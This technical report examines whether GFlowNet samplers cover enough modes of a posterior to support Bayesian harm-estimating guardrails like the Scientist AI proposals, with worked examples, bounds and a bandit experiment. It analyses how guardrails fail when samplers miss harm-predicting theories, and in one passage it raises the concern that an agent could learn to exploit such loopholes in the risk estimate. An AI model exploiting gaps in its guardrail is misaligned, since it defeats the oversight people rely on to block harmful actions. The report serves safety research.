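# Mode coverage of GFlowNet samplers and how far it supports Bayesian AI guardrails

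## What a GFlowNet is and why a safety guardrail might use one

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object, such as a molecule or a graph, step by step. Its designers choose a score for every possible object and train the network to produce each object with probability proportional to its score. An early use was the search for new molecules that bind to a protein. Some AI safety researchers want to use GFlowNets to generate explanations of how the world works, so that a computer can check what a proposed action would do if each explanation were true.

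A guardrail checks an AI agent's proposed actions before they take effect. It estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, a separate predictor forecasts the consequences, and the patch is deployed only if the forecast stays within preset limits.

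Past evidence usually fits more than one explanation. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2025) gives the example of daily weather and barometer records, which show that the two vary together. The records fit two theories equally well: that the weather moves the needle, and that the needle moves the weather. The theories predict different things only when somebody pushes the needle by hand. An agent's action is often a push of that sort, so a guardrail that has settled on one theory without flagging the other can be confidently wrong about what the action will do.

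### Three theories about a patch

Suppose a company's server keeps crashing and an agent proposes a patch. Three theories could explain the crash logs. In this report, a theory is a complete hypothesis about how the world produces the observations, including how likely an action is to cause harm. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Reward | Posterior | Probability of harm from the patch |
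|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a memory leak, which the patch repairs | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.44 | 0.001 |
| B: faulty hardware, which the patch leaves alone | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| C: two programs writing to one database, which the patch turns into corrupted records | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.22 | 0.5 |

The prior is the theory's probability before seeing the logs, and the likelihood is the probability of those logs if the theory is true. The GFlowNet literature calls their product the reward. The three rewards rank the theories correctly, but they add up to 0.027 instead of 1. This sum is the normalizing constant, $Z$. Dividing each reward by $Z$ gives the posterior, which is the probability of each theory given the logs.

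The guardrail estimates the harm by averaging the last column, weighting each theory by its posterior. This gives about 11.5%, nearly all of it from theory C, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% blocks the patch. If theory C is removed and its probability is shared between the other two, the estimate falls to about 0.5% and the patch goes through. This happens even though theories A and B are unchanged and their relative weights are exactly right.

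### Why nobody can list the posterior

Realistic sets of theories are too large to list in a table, as one can with three theories. For example, causal graphs draw an arrow from each cause to its effect and contain no loops, and Deleu counts about $10^{18}$ of them on 10 variables and about $10^{72}$ on 20. In February 2024, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed using computer programs as theories, and there are infinitely many of those. His prior is proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length in bits. Ten extra bits therefore make a program about a thousand times less probable at the outset, but the number of programs is still infinite.

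The reward of a single theory may be easy to compute, although Deleu notes that the likelihood of a graph, averaged over its unknown numerical parameters, has an exact formula only for some families of models. The constant $Z$ makes direct calculation infeasible because computing it requires the reward of every possible theory.

A guardrail doesn't need the full list if it can draw theories at random according to their posterior probabilities. In a thousand draws, theory C would appear about 220 times, and the average harm prediction would be close to 11.5%.

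The traditional way to draw such samples is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A program starts from some graph, proposes a small change such as adding or removing an arrow, and accepts or rejects the change based on the ratio of the two graphs' rewards, in which $Z$ cancels. If it runs long enough, the program spends time at each graph in proportion to that graph's posterior probability, but this may take too long to be practical. High-reward theories tend to come in clusters. A mode is such a cluster, or a single theory that stands out from its surroundings. When poor theories fill the space between two modes, a program that moves in small steps seldom crosses from one to the other.

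Amortized sampling does the heavy computation in advance, by training a neural network once. Each later draw is a quick pass through the network that starts from scratch and does not depend on the previous draw. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) write in *GFlowNet Foundations* that this trades a hard sampling problem for a hard training problem. They add that training would be just as hopeless if the modes had no common structure from which the network could guess where unvisited modes are.

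A second drawback is that any error left after training carries over into a GFlowNet's samples unless someone adds a correction. An MCMC program keeps checking its moves against the target as it runs, whereas *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) describes a GFlowNet as building exploration into a direct sampler.

### How a GFlowNet builds a theory

In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) built a GFlowNet that samples causal graphs. It is a good example of the procedure because each graph is already a small theory.

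The program starts from the initial state $s_0$, a graph with all its variables and no arrows. The network takes the current graph and returns a probability for each arrow that could be added and one for stopping. A filter sets the probability to zero for any arrow that is already there or would close a loop. These probabilities make up the forward policy, $P_F(s' \mid s)$, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The program draws a move from this policy, updates the graph and repeats until it draws the stop action. The final graph is the sample, $x$, and the sequence of states leading to it is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0 \to s_1 \to \dots \to s_n = x)$.

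Deleu and colleagues set the reward $R(x)$ to the prior of the graph times the likelihood of the data, so sampling in proportion to this reward means sampling from the posterior.

A GFlowNet can build the same graph in many ways because it can add the arrows in any order, and much of the method is designed to handle this. A graph with $k$ arrows can be built by $k!$ routes, which is six for three arrows and more than 3.6 million for ten. The probability of producing the graph is the sum of the probabilities of all these routes, and adding up millions of terms for every training example is impractical.

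The method therefore uses a backward policy, $P_B(s \mid s')$, which gives a probability to each state $s$ that could have come just before state $s'$. Applied step by step from a finished graph back to the empty one, it divides the graph's reward among the routes that lead to it. Engineers can train the backward policy or fix it. The simplest choice gives every possible previous state equal probability, so each of the six routes to a three-arrow graph gets a sixth of the graph's reward.

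The last component is a single trainable number, $Z_\theta$, which estimates the normalizing constant $Z$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for everything the training adjusts. The word "flow" comes from picturing water in pipes. An amount $Z$ enters at the initial state, the forward policy splits the stream at each junction, and the sampler is correct when the amount of water that reaches each finished object equals that object's reward.

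### The trajectory balance loss

A loss is the number that training tries to bring down. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced the one that has become standard for GFlowNets. Let $P_F(\tau)$ be the product of the forward policy's probabilities along a trajectory $\tau$ that ends in $x$, and let $P_B(\tau \mid x)$ be the product of the backward policy's probabilities along the same route in reverse. The loss on that trajectory is

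$$\text{loss}(\tau) = \Big( \log\big[ Z_\theta \, P_F(\tau) \big] - \log\big[ R(x) \, P_B(\tau \mid x) \big] \Big)^2 .$$

The first square bracket is the flow the network currently sends along this route. The second is the flow that should arrive by it, which is the route's share of the reward. When the two are equal, their logarithms cancel and the loss is zero.

Suppose two routes lead to theory C from the table, with half the reward each, and $Z_\theta$ already has the right value, 0.027. The loss on a route is zero when the forward policy takes it with probability $0.006 \times 0.5 / 0.027$, or about 0.11, so that the two routes together give the posterior probability of 0.22. If the policy instead takes each route once in 10,000 attempts, the loss on either is about 49, which is a strong signal to correct the policy, but training receives it only if it tries one of those routes.

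Whitammer and colleagues prove that if every reward is positive and the loss is zero on every complete trajectory, the forward policy samples objects with probability exactly proportional to reward. Zero loss means that $Z_\theta \, P_F(\tau)$ equals $R(x) \, P_B(\tau \mid x)$ for each trajectory $\tau$ that ends in $x$. Summing over all these trajectories gives $Z_\theta$ times the probability of producing $x$ on the left, and $R(x)$ on the right, because the backward probabilities add up to 1. The probability of $x$ is therefore $R(x)/Z_\theta$, and since probabilities sum to 1, $Z_\theta$ must equal the true normalizing constant.

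The word "every" matters a great deal there. Whitammer and colleagues also give a version closer to practice, in which the result holds if training reaches the global minimum of the average loss, over all possible policies and values of $Z$, while drawing trajectories from a source with full support. Full support means that each possible trajectory has some chance of being drawn. Even so, any feasible training run could still miss most of $10^{72}$ graphs, and a low average loss on the trajectories it did visit would not guarantee anything about the rest.

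Deleu and colleagues trained their graph sampler with a different loss, a version of detailed balance, which compares neighbouring states instead of whole routes. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026), losses of this general family have dominated GFlowNet training and are closely related to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning usually looks for whatever earns the most reward, whereas a GFlowNet has to sample everything that earns some reward, in proportion to that reward. This makes it attractive to anyone who wants to keep considering several theories.

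### The Scientist AI proposals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped to develop GFlowNets, is the main advocate of using such samplers for safety. In *AI Scientists*, a blog post of May 2023, he proposed an AI that generates theories but takes no actions. A second network would learn from it to answer questions, such as whether another system's action might do major harm, and a guardrail would reject actions whose risk of harm was above "a tiny but human-chosen threshold". He cited the causal-graph sampler of Deleu and colleagues as an early step towards the posterior approximations this requires. He also wrote that larger networks trained for longer are guaranteed to converge to the correct Bayesian answers.

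Later that year, Bengio connected the idea to GFlowNets in the abstract of a workshop talk, *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*. He again says that the error goes to zero as network size and training time grow, but adds that the sampler needs an exploratory training policy to discover modes.

In the February 2024 post, Bengio proposes that an AI that kept track of all the plausible theories could refuse any action for which at least one of them predicts major harm. He argues that an action that passes this test is safe because the true theory is among the plausible ones. He and his co-authors later turned this rule into mathematical bounds on the probability of harm. He proposes using amortized inference to find the plausible theories, which appeals to him because assurance should grow with computing power, without more observations.

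He then lists the ways the network could err. It might get the probabilities slightly wrong, or produce theories that the data do not support. Neither worries him much, since training can correct the first error and the second mostly makes the guardrail too strict. He calls a missed mode, a plausible theory to which the network gives almost no probability, "the really serious danger". Drawing more samples from the network does not expose the gap, because the network almost never produces the missing theory. He proposes exploring during training and supplying the network with theories that humans have already written down, which would limit the gaps to theories that humans have missed too.

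*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the plan. It lists GFlowNet objectives among the methods for approximating the posterior over theories, and it proposes using the system, called Scientist AI, as a guardrail for other AIs. The paper's case for the Bayesian approach is that nothing in ordinary training makes a system keep both of two equally good explanations, so the system may drop the one that predicts harm.

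The paper makes two claims about computation. The first is that the correct posterior is the unique optimum of the training objective, reached when the loss is exactly zero. For trajectory balance, this is the theorem above, and it is sound. The second is that one can keep enlarging the network and always see improvement, limited only by computation. The theorem does not establish this, because it identifies the optimum but not how fast training gets there, or whether each additional month of computing helps the sampler find any particular theory it has missed.

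Two pages later, the same authors concede most of the point. They compare training to a person with poor sight and an altimeter searching for all the mountains in the world, who can never be sure of having found them all without standing on every spot. They also note that researchers have so far tried these methods only on narrow domains, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the aim of approximating a Bayesian posterior and using the result as a guardrail, but with a different design.

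The proposals rely on a sampler that is exactly right in the limit, and their author has identified the error that would do the most harm before that limit is reached. In experiments so far, that error appears to be common. According to *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026), many GFlowNets finish training with samples from only some of the places where rewards are high, and seldom or never produce the other modes. Most of those experiments involve grids, molecules and small graphs, which are very different from theories about what a software patch will do. The implications for a guardrail depend on which theories a sampler misses, how much probability those theories hold, and whether anyone could notice that they were missing.

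## What the guardrail needs the sampler to cover

The damage from a missed theory depends on how the guardrail combines many theories into one harm estimate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of combining them and proves bounds on the true probability of harm.

Several theories may fit the data equally well when only one is correct and nobody knows which. If the guardrail follows the majority of them on whether an action is dangerous, it may go against the correct theory. Using the highest probability of harm that any of the theories gives is safe, because the true probability cannot exceed it. But for any action, a large enough set of theories will always include one that predicts disaster, so the guardrail needs a principled way to ignore implausible theories.

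### Three harm estimates

For one proposed action, let $w(\tau)$ be the posterior probability of theory $\tau$, and let $h(\tau)$ be the probability of harm if $\tau$ is true.

The posterior average is the calculation from the patch example:

$$\text{average} = \sum_\tau w(\tau)\,h(\tau).$$

The product rule selects the theory with the largest $w(\tau)\,h(\tau)$ and uses that theory's $h$ as the estimate. To be selected, a theory has to be fairly plausible and give harm a fairly high probability.

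The credible-set maximum first ranks the theories from most to least probable. The theory in position $n$ belongs to the credible set if

$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The estimate is the highest $h$ in the set. In the patch example, theory C has a posterior of 0.22 and ranks last of three, so it belongs to the set if $\alpha$ is 0.2 and drops out if $\alpha$ is 0.25. A smaller $\alpha$ means a larger set and a more cautious guardrail.

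The credible set comes from earlier work on imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that copies a human demonstrator. The program takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the credible set assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it requests help from the human. It therefore requests help more often when the models' predictions differ more.

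The Scientist AI designs rely mainly on the average. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues want a second neural network to learn this average. In their 2026 design, the guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail blocks the answer when the difference, measured in log-odds, reaches a threshold. A learned sampler can still propose sets of explanatory statements for the predictor to average over.

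### Why the bounds hold when the posterior is exact

The average is the correct probability of harm for somebody who holds the stated prior and has seen the data. It is not an upper bound on the harm under the true theory, $\tau^*$, but it does limit it. Every term in the sum is zero or more, so the average is at least $w(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*)$, and therefore

$$h(\tau^*) \le \frac{\text{average}}{w(\tau^*)}.$$

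If the true theory has a posterior $w(\tau^*)$ of 0.02, an average harm probability of 0.01 is compatible with a true harm probability as high as 0.5. The value of $w(\tau^*)$ is also unknown.

The product rule does give an upper bound, once there is enough data. It requires observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and a countable list of theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory eventually has a higher posterior than any other. Call the theory that the product rule selects $\tilde\tau$. From then on,

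$$w(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The left inequality holds because no theory has more weight than $\tau^*$, and the right one because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $w(\tau^*)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$.

"Eventually" can mean after thousands of observations. Bengio and colleagues do not give a general rate, but they note that each observation adds, on average, a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of the true theory against a rival. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two theories predict the data. If the truth is a fair coin and the rival theory gives heads a probability of 51%, the amount is about 0.0002 per toss. A rival that starts out ten times as probable as the true theory would remain more probable for about 11,500 tosses.

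The proof also requires every pair of theories to predict different observations. The two barometer theories from the previous section predict the same observations, so more records of the same kind would never distinguish them.

The bound for the credible-set maximum drops both requirements. Observations may depend on one another, their distribution may shift over time, and theories may coincide. The true theory still has to be on the list. If $\delta$ is the risk of failure that the designers accept, the condition is

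$$\alpha < \delta \times \text{prior of the true theory}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory always stays in the credible set, so the maximum probability of harm over the theories in that set is never below the true probability.

The proof tracks $1/w(\tau^*)$, which equals 1 plus the sum of every rival's odds against the truth. Each new observation $z$ multiplies a rival's odds by $P_{\text{rival}}(z)/P_{\text{true}}(z)$. When the truth generates the observations, the expected value of that ratio is

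$$\sum_z P_{\text{true}}(z)\,\frac{P_{\text{rival}}(z)}{P_{\text{true}}(z)} \le 1,$$

because the true probabilities cancel and the rival's add up to at most 1. So $1/w(\tau^*)$ never rises on average. A result called Ville's inequality says that a positive quantity of this kind has a chance of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, and so stays above $\alpha$. Any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is in the credible set, because the sum in the definition cannot exceed 1.

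Bengio and colleagues compare $1/w(\tau^*)$ to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. The probability that such a price multiplies by $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, because otherwise someone could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting.

Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult because nobody knows the prior of a theory they haven't identified. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below an estimate of that prior. In their toy example, with about half a million candidate models, they used $10^{-14}$.

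### A cautious theory with 2% of the probability

This invented example has only two theories about a proposed action. A benign theory has a posterior of 0.98 and gives a probability of harm of 0.001. A cautious theory has a posterior of 0.02 and gives a probability of harm of 0.9. The guardrail rejects actions whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.01.

With the exact posterior, the average is $0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.9$, or about 0.019. Under the product rule, the cautious theory scores 0.018 and the benign one 0.00098, so the estimate is the cautious theory's 0.9. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, both theories are in the credible set, and the maximum is also 0.9. The guardrail rejects the action under all three estimates.

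If the sampler misses the cautious theory, all three values fall to 0.001 and the guardrail allows the action. The table also shows the case where the sampler finds the cautious theory but gives it too little weight, and the guardrail uses the sampler's weights without correcting them.

| Weight the sampler gives the cautious theory | Average | Product rule | Credible-set maximum ($\alpha = 0.01$) |
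|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (correct) | 0.019, reject | 0.9, reject | 0.9, reject |
| 0.005 (a quarter) | 0.0055, allow | 0.9, reject | 0.001, allow |
| 0.0002 (a hundredth) | 0.0012, allow | 0.001, allow | 0.001, allow |
| 0 (missed) | 0.001, allow | 0.001, allow | 0.001, allow |

The average is the most fragile here, because it drops below the threshold once the sampler halves the weight of the cautious theory. The credible-set maximum fails at about the same point, though a smaller $\alpha$ would let it tolerate a larger error. The product rule tolerates errors up to about a factor of 18.

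In practice, a guardrail works from a limited number of draws instead of the sampler's exact weights. If the sampler gives the cautious theory its correct weight of 2%, the chance that the theory never appears in 200 draws is $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%. If the sampler underweights it a hundredfold, the chance is $0.9998^{200}$, or 96%, and it would take about 20,000 draws to reduce that to 1.8%.

Averaging the harm predictions over the draws has a further problem. The average exceeds 0.01 only if the cautious theory appears at least three times in 200 draws. About 24% of the time, even a faithful sampler draws that theory no more than twice, and the guardrail then allows the action.

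A better procedure is to compute the reward of each distinct theory sampled and use it as that theory's weight. Each theory then needs to appear only once to recover the ratio of 0.98 to 0.02, and all three estimates are correct. The sampler's proportions no longer matter much, as long as the rewards are accurate and every important theory appears at least once.

### How close to the posterior is close enough

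Researchers often measure a sampler's overall error by its total variation distance from the target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It limits how large the error of the average can be.

Let $q(\tau)$ be the probability that the sampler gives to theory $\tau$. The exact average minus the sampler's average is

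$$\sum_\tau \big(w(\tau) - q(\tau)\big)\,h(\tau).$$

Theories the sampler underweights add to this sum, and those it overweights subtract from it. Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when every underweighted theory gives harm a probability of 1 and every other theory gives it 0. The sum then equals the total probability missing from the underweighted theories, which is the total variation distance. The same argument with the roles swapped bounds the error in the other direction, so the average is never wrong by more than this distance.

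In the example, a sampler that misses the cautious theory is 0.02 from the posterior, and the average is wrong by 0.018. The bound is nearly tight because the missing theory predicts harm with near certainty.

An estimate of $e$ therefore guarantees only that the exact average is at most $e$ plus the distance. If the distance is above the threshold, even an estimate of zero is consistent with an exact average that should have stopped the action. A distance of 0.02 would be excellent for many uses of a sampler, but it is too large for a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01. If the threshold were a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the distance would need to be below one in a million.

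This is a worst case. A sampler at a distance of 0.3 does not distort the average if the theories it neglects make the same harm predictions as those it finds. When the distance is large, the estimate may still be right, but it is not guaranteed to be.

The distance is less informative about the two estimates that rely on a single theory. Losing a theory with a weight of 0.02 changes the distribution by only 0.02 but lowers the credible-set maximum from 0.9 to 0.001. Every theory whose posterior exceeds the distance still gets some probability from the sampler, so ensuring that no theory with a posterior of $10^{-5}$ is missing requires a distance below $10^{-5}$.

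### Missed theories and spurious theories

A sampler can also make the opposite error and produce a spurious theory, one it draws far more often than the posterior warrants. If a spurious theory predicts harm, the guardrail refuses actions that were fine. People may switch off a guardrail that refuses too much, but the error itself doesn't let harmful actions through.

A spurious theory that predicts safety is a bigger problem for the average. If half the draws in the two-theory example went to a third theory that had no real support in the data and predicted a harm probability of 0.001, the average would fall from 0.019 to just under 0.01, and the guardrail would allow the action.

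The guardrail can catch either kind of spurious theory because the theory is in the sample. It computes the theory's reward, which is its prior times its likelihood, and compares it with the rewards of the other sampled theories. If a theory makes up half the draws but has a thousandth of the reward of the other theories, the comparison shows that it is spurious.

The check is only as good as the likelihood, though. Bengio and colleagues expect in their 2025 proposal that a large system would have to estimate likelihoods with its own neural network, because each theory and each piece of data would describe only part of the world. They also expect these estimates will probably be too low for theories whose predictions take a lot of computation. A correct, detailed theory of how an action goes wrong could therefore get too little weight even if the sampler finds it.

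Recomputing rewards can't correct for a theory the sampler missed. The harm estimate will still be wrong even if the sampled theories all have accurate rewards in the right ratios, as theories A and B did in the patch example.

Putting a confidence interval around the predicted probability of harm doesn't help much either if the sampler has missed a theory. In their comparison with a search for mountains, Bengio and colleagues distinguish missing a mountain from finding it and getting its shape slightly wrong. They propose using the interval, and acting on its cautious end, for errors of shape. In the two-theory example, a sampler that had never produced the cautious theory might give an estimate of 0.001 with an interval from 0.0005 to 0.002. The interval would reflect only the spread among the theories the sampler had produced, and the correct value of 0.019 would lie far outside it.

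Missing a benign theory usually makes the guardrail too strict, so the sampler most needs to find the theories that predict harm. The number of modes found doesn't measure this, because a sampler could find 999 of 1,000 modes and miss the only one that predicts harm, or find half of them and miss nothing relevant to the action.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails based on all three estimates in a small simulated bandit game, in which an agent chooses among levers, called arms, that pay out at different rates. Each of the 10 arms had a list of 10 zeros and ones that the agent could see. An arm's average reward was the number of positions in which both its list and a hidden list of the same length had a one, with random noise added to each payout. Each of the $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible hidden lists counted as a theory.

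If a reward exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent preferred arms with high expected rewards, so it favoured the dangerous ones. The setup was meant to resemble a business in which profit conflicts with safety. Episodes also ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the guardrail rejected every arm.

The experiment compared the three guardrails over 10,000 episodes with a fourth, "cheating" guardrail that used the true theory. The cheating guardrail prevented almost all explosions when the threshold was low enough. At a threshold of 0.1, it gave little protection even with the true theory, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of an explosion. The guardrail based on the average also prevented explosions at low thresholds and allowed many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

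The credible-set maximum's results depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail used only the most probable theories, rejected few actions and allowed frequent explosions. With $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost everything, so explosions and rewards were both rare. Intermediate values performed similarly to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The product rule was about as strict as the credible-set maximum with a low $\alpha$, although the game violated the assumptions behind the product rule's bound.

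A separate set of 10,000 episodes measured how often the credible-set maximum was at least as high as the true probability of harm. Each hidden list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, a bound that falls below zero once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. The measured rate was well above this bound for larger values of $\alpha$. But among actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate, so the good overall rate came from the less dangerous actions.

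The experiment did not test a sampler, because with only 1,024 theories a computer can update the probability of every one after each payout. Bengio describes the experiments as toy settings with exact Bayesian calculations in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper. No theory could be missing unless the rule itself excluded it. The experiment therefore shows how the three estimates behave when the posterior is right, but not how they behave when a neural network supplies it.

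The runs with a high $\alpha$ hint at what could happen when a sampler misses theories. In those runs, the guardrail deliberately discards the less probable theories, so it uses only a few, much as it would if its sampler never found the others. In the game, this led to explosions. Designers can lower $\alpha$ when they see this happening, but they have no such setting to recover theories that the sampler misses.

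### From an exact posterior to a trained sampler

Bengio and colleagues end with six open problems, and three of them concern the step from an exact posterior to an approximate one.

The first question is how to estimate the posterior when there are too many theories to list. The proposed answer is amortized inference. The case for its feasibility rests on work on causal graphs and language models, which shows that networks can learn to sample from such posteriors. That work would also have to show that the networks don't lose the theories a guardrail depends on.

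The guardrail also has to find a cautious theory while the agent waits for an answer. The paper suggests sampling at a low temperature, which means raising the target's weights to a high power so that the largest ones dominate. Whether this helps depends on the weights. In the two-theory example, squaring the posterior weights would cut the cautious theory's share from 2% to about 0.04%. If the weights were posterior times harm, the sampler would draw the cautious theory about 95% of the time, and squaring them would raise that to 99.7%. Such a sampler has to adapt to each new action, because $h$ changes with the action, and it can also miss modes.

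The remaining problem is approximation error. A learned predictor will be wrong in places, and the paper asks how to correct for this conservatively. It also raises the concern that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. One such loophole would be an action that is dangerous only according to a theory the sampler has missed.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes a related argument about agents that must stay close to a model of human behaviour. It warns that an optimizer can exploit unusual possibilities that a full Bayesian average is not confident enough to rule out, and it uses the credible set instead because the set is more robust.

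Bengio and colleagues prefer the credible-set maximum for its stronger guarantee, but remark that approximating the credible set is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior. This is probably because an average changes little if the sampler misses many theories whose combined weight is tiny, whereas a maximum can change completely if it misses one. In the two-theory example, $\alpha$ was 0.01, which at a failure risk of 5% covers the true theory only if its prior was above 0.2. In the bandit game, the same failure risk requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. A faithful sampler would need roughly 60,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding a theory with a posterior that small. If theories are computer programs and the true one is 100 bits long, its prior is around $10^{-30}$. A sampler would have practically no chance of drawing a theory near the corresponding cut-off, so the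 guardrail would need some way of searching for it directly.

The 2026 design leaves this issue open. Bengio and colleagues propose conservative margins to absorb the predictor's approximation error, but they leave quantifying that error to future work, so nobody can yet say how wide the margins should be. Their main safety theorem concerns predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, also says that the argument excludes one-off honest mistakes.

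A missed theory does not fit neatly into that division. It is an honest mistake, caused by too little search, but it can cause repeated errors. In one of the paper's illustrations, a chatbot can cause severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The paper stresses that its theorem does not assume independence, and a missing theory is a good reason not to assume it. If the guardrail lacks the one theory that explains why such messages are dangerous, that gap may lead it to approve all 10,000.

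## How training leaves modes out

The trajectory balance guarantee requires zero loss on every route, but training covers only some routes, and in many set-ups the sampler being trained generates those routes.

### Two modes, one of them missing

Suppose a target has two modes, each with a reward of 1 and a single route to it. A correct sampler gives each mode a probability of one half, and the correct normalizing constant is 2. Now suppose training instead produces a sampler that gives the second mode a probability of one in a million, with a learned $Z_\theta$ of 1.

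With one route per mode, the loss is the square of $\log(Z_\theta \times \text{probability} / \text{reward})$. For the first mode this is about $10^{-12}$. For the second it is

$$\big(\log 10^{-6}\big)^2 \approx (-13.8)^2 \approx 191.$$

On-policy training draws its routes from the sampler's current policy, so the second mode contributes only a millionth of its loss to the average:

$$0.999999 \times 10^{-12} + 0.000001 \times 191 \approx 0.0002.$$

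Anyone watching this number would think that training had finished, although half the target is missing.

Fresh samples are hardly more informative. The chance that 100,000 draws include the second mode is $1 - 0.999999^{100{,}000}$, or about 10%. Raising that to 95% takes about three million draws.

Sampling the second mode once doesn't repair the sampler either. Suppose the mode appears once in a training batch of 1,000 routes. Averaged over the batch, it contributes $2 \times 13.8 / 1{,}000$, or about 0.028, to the gradient on its log-odds. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, the log-odds rise by 0.0028, when they need to rise by 13.8. The mode's probability is now 1.003 in a million, so it will take about another million draws to sample it again.

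Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, describe the general pattern by splitting the routes into those that lead to easy modes, $A$, and those that lead to hard ones, $B$. If $Q$ is the share of training routes that goes to each group, then

$$\text{average loss} = Q(A) \times \text{loss on } A \;+\; Q(B) \times \text{loss on } B.$$

Training fits the easy group first, so the first term vanishes. The remaining signal is proportional to $Q(B)$, which is tiny because the sampler seldom reaches $B$. The paper also proves that the average on-policy loss can be exactly zero even when the sampler gives some objects zero probability, because the sampler matches the reward of everything it does produce. Neural networks normally give every allowed move some probability, so real samplers come close to this extreme without reaching it.

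How much a small loss is worth therefore depends on where training measured it. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound that makes this precise. It limits the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions between sampler and target, which is zero only if the two match. In the two-mode example, the bound is at most

$$\sqrt{\text{coverage factor} \times \text{average loss}}.$$

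The coverage factor is the largest value obtained by dividing each route's share of the disagreement between sampler and target by the probability that training visits that route. Here the second mode accounts for half the disagreement and receives a millionth of the visits, so the factor is 500,000 and the bound is about 10, compared with a true value of 6.9. If training had visited both modes equally often, the factor would be 1, and an average loss of 0.0002 would guarantee a value of at most 0.014.

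Nobody can compute the factor for a real target, because it depends on the unknown disagreement. Earlier bounds that Deleu gives have a similar limitation, because they use the largest error on any complete route, which may well be one never tried during training.

### A chain with a reward at each end

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) uses a chain of 100 states to show how training can leave modes out. The sampler starts at the first state. At each state it either exits, which makes that state the finished object, or advances to the next one. The first and last states each have a reward of 101, and the 98 states between them each have a reward of 1. The total reward is 300, so a correct sampler exits at the first state about 34% of the time and at the last state equally often.

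An untrained sampler exits half the time at every state, so it reaches the far end with probability $0.5^{99}$, or about $10^{-30}$. Training first makes the sampler exit sooner, because the only high reward it has found is at the start. A sampler that had visited only the first five states, and had learned to sample them correctly, would exit immediately with probability 101/105, or 96%.

On-policy training found the far end after about 190,000 routes and had still not converged after 200,000. The sampler kept a separate exit probability for each state in a table, so it could have represented the right answer exactly. Malek and colleagues also report that two standard ways of adding randomness, flattening the policy's probabilities and mixing in random moves, were not enough to solve the problem.

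The sampler reached the far end of the chain much sooner than one would expect from the figure of $10^{-30}$, probably because it learned the low-reward states one after another along the way. Once it has learned every state but the last, it reaches the state next to the far end about once in 200 attempts. If the middle states had a reward of 0.001 instead of 1, the same sampler would reach that state only about once in 100,000 attempts.

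The remedy in the paper is a second, auxiliary GFlowNet that looks for places where the main one is wrong. Its reward for a route is

$$R_{\text{aux}} = R + \lambda \times \text{loss of the main sampler on that route},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the loss counts. The main sampler then trains on a mixture of its own routes and the auxiliary's. In the two-mode example with $\lambda = 1$, the auxiliary reward of the second mode would be 192, against 1 for the first, so a fully trained auxiliary would go to the neglected mode more than 99% of the time.

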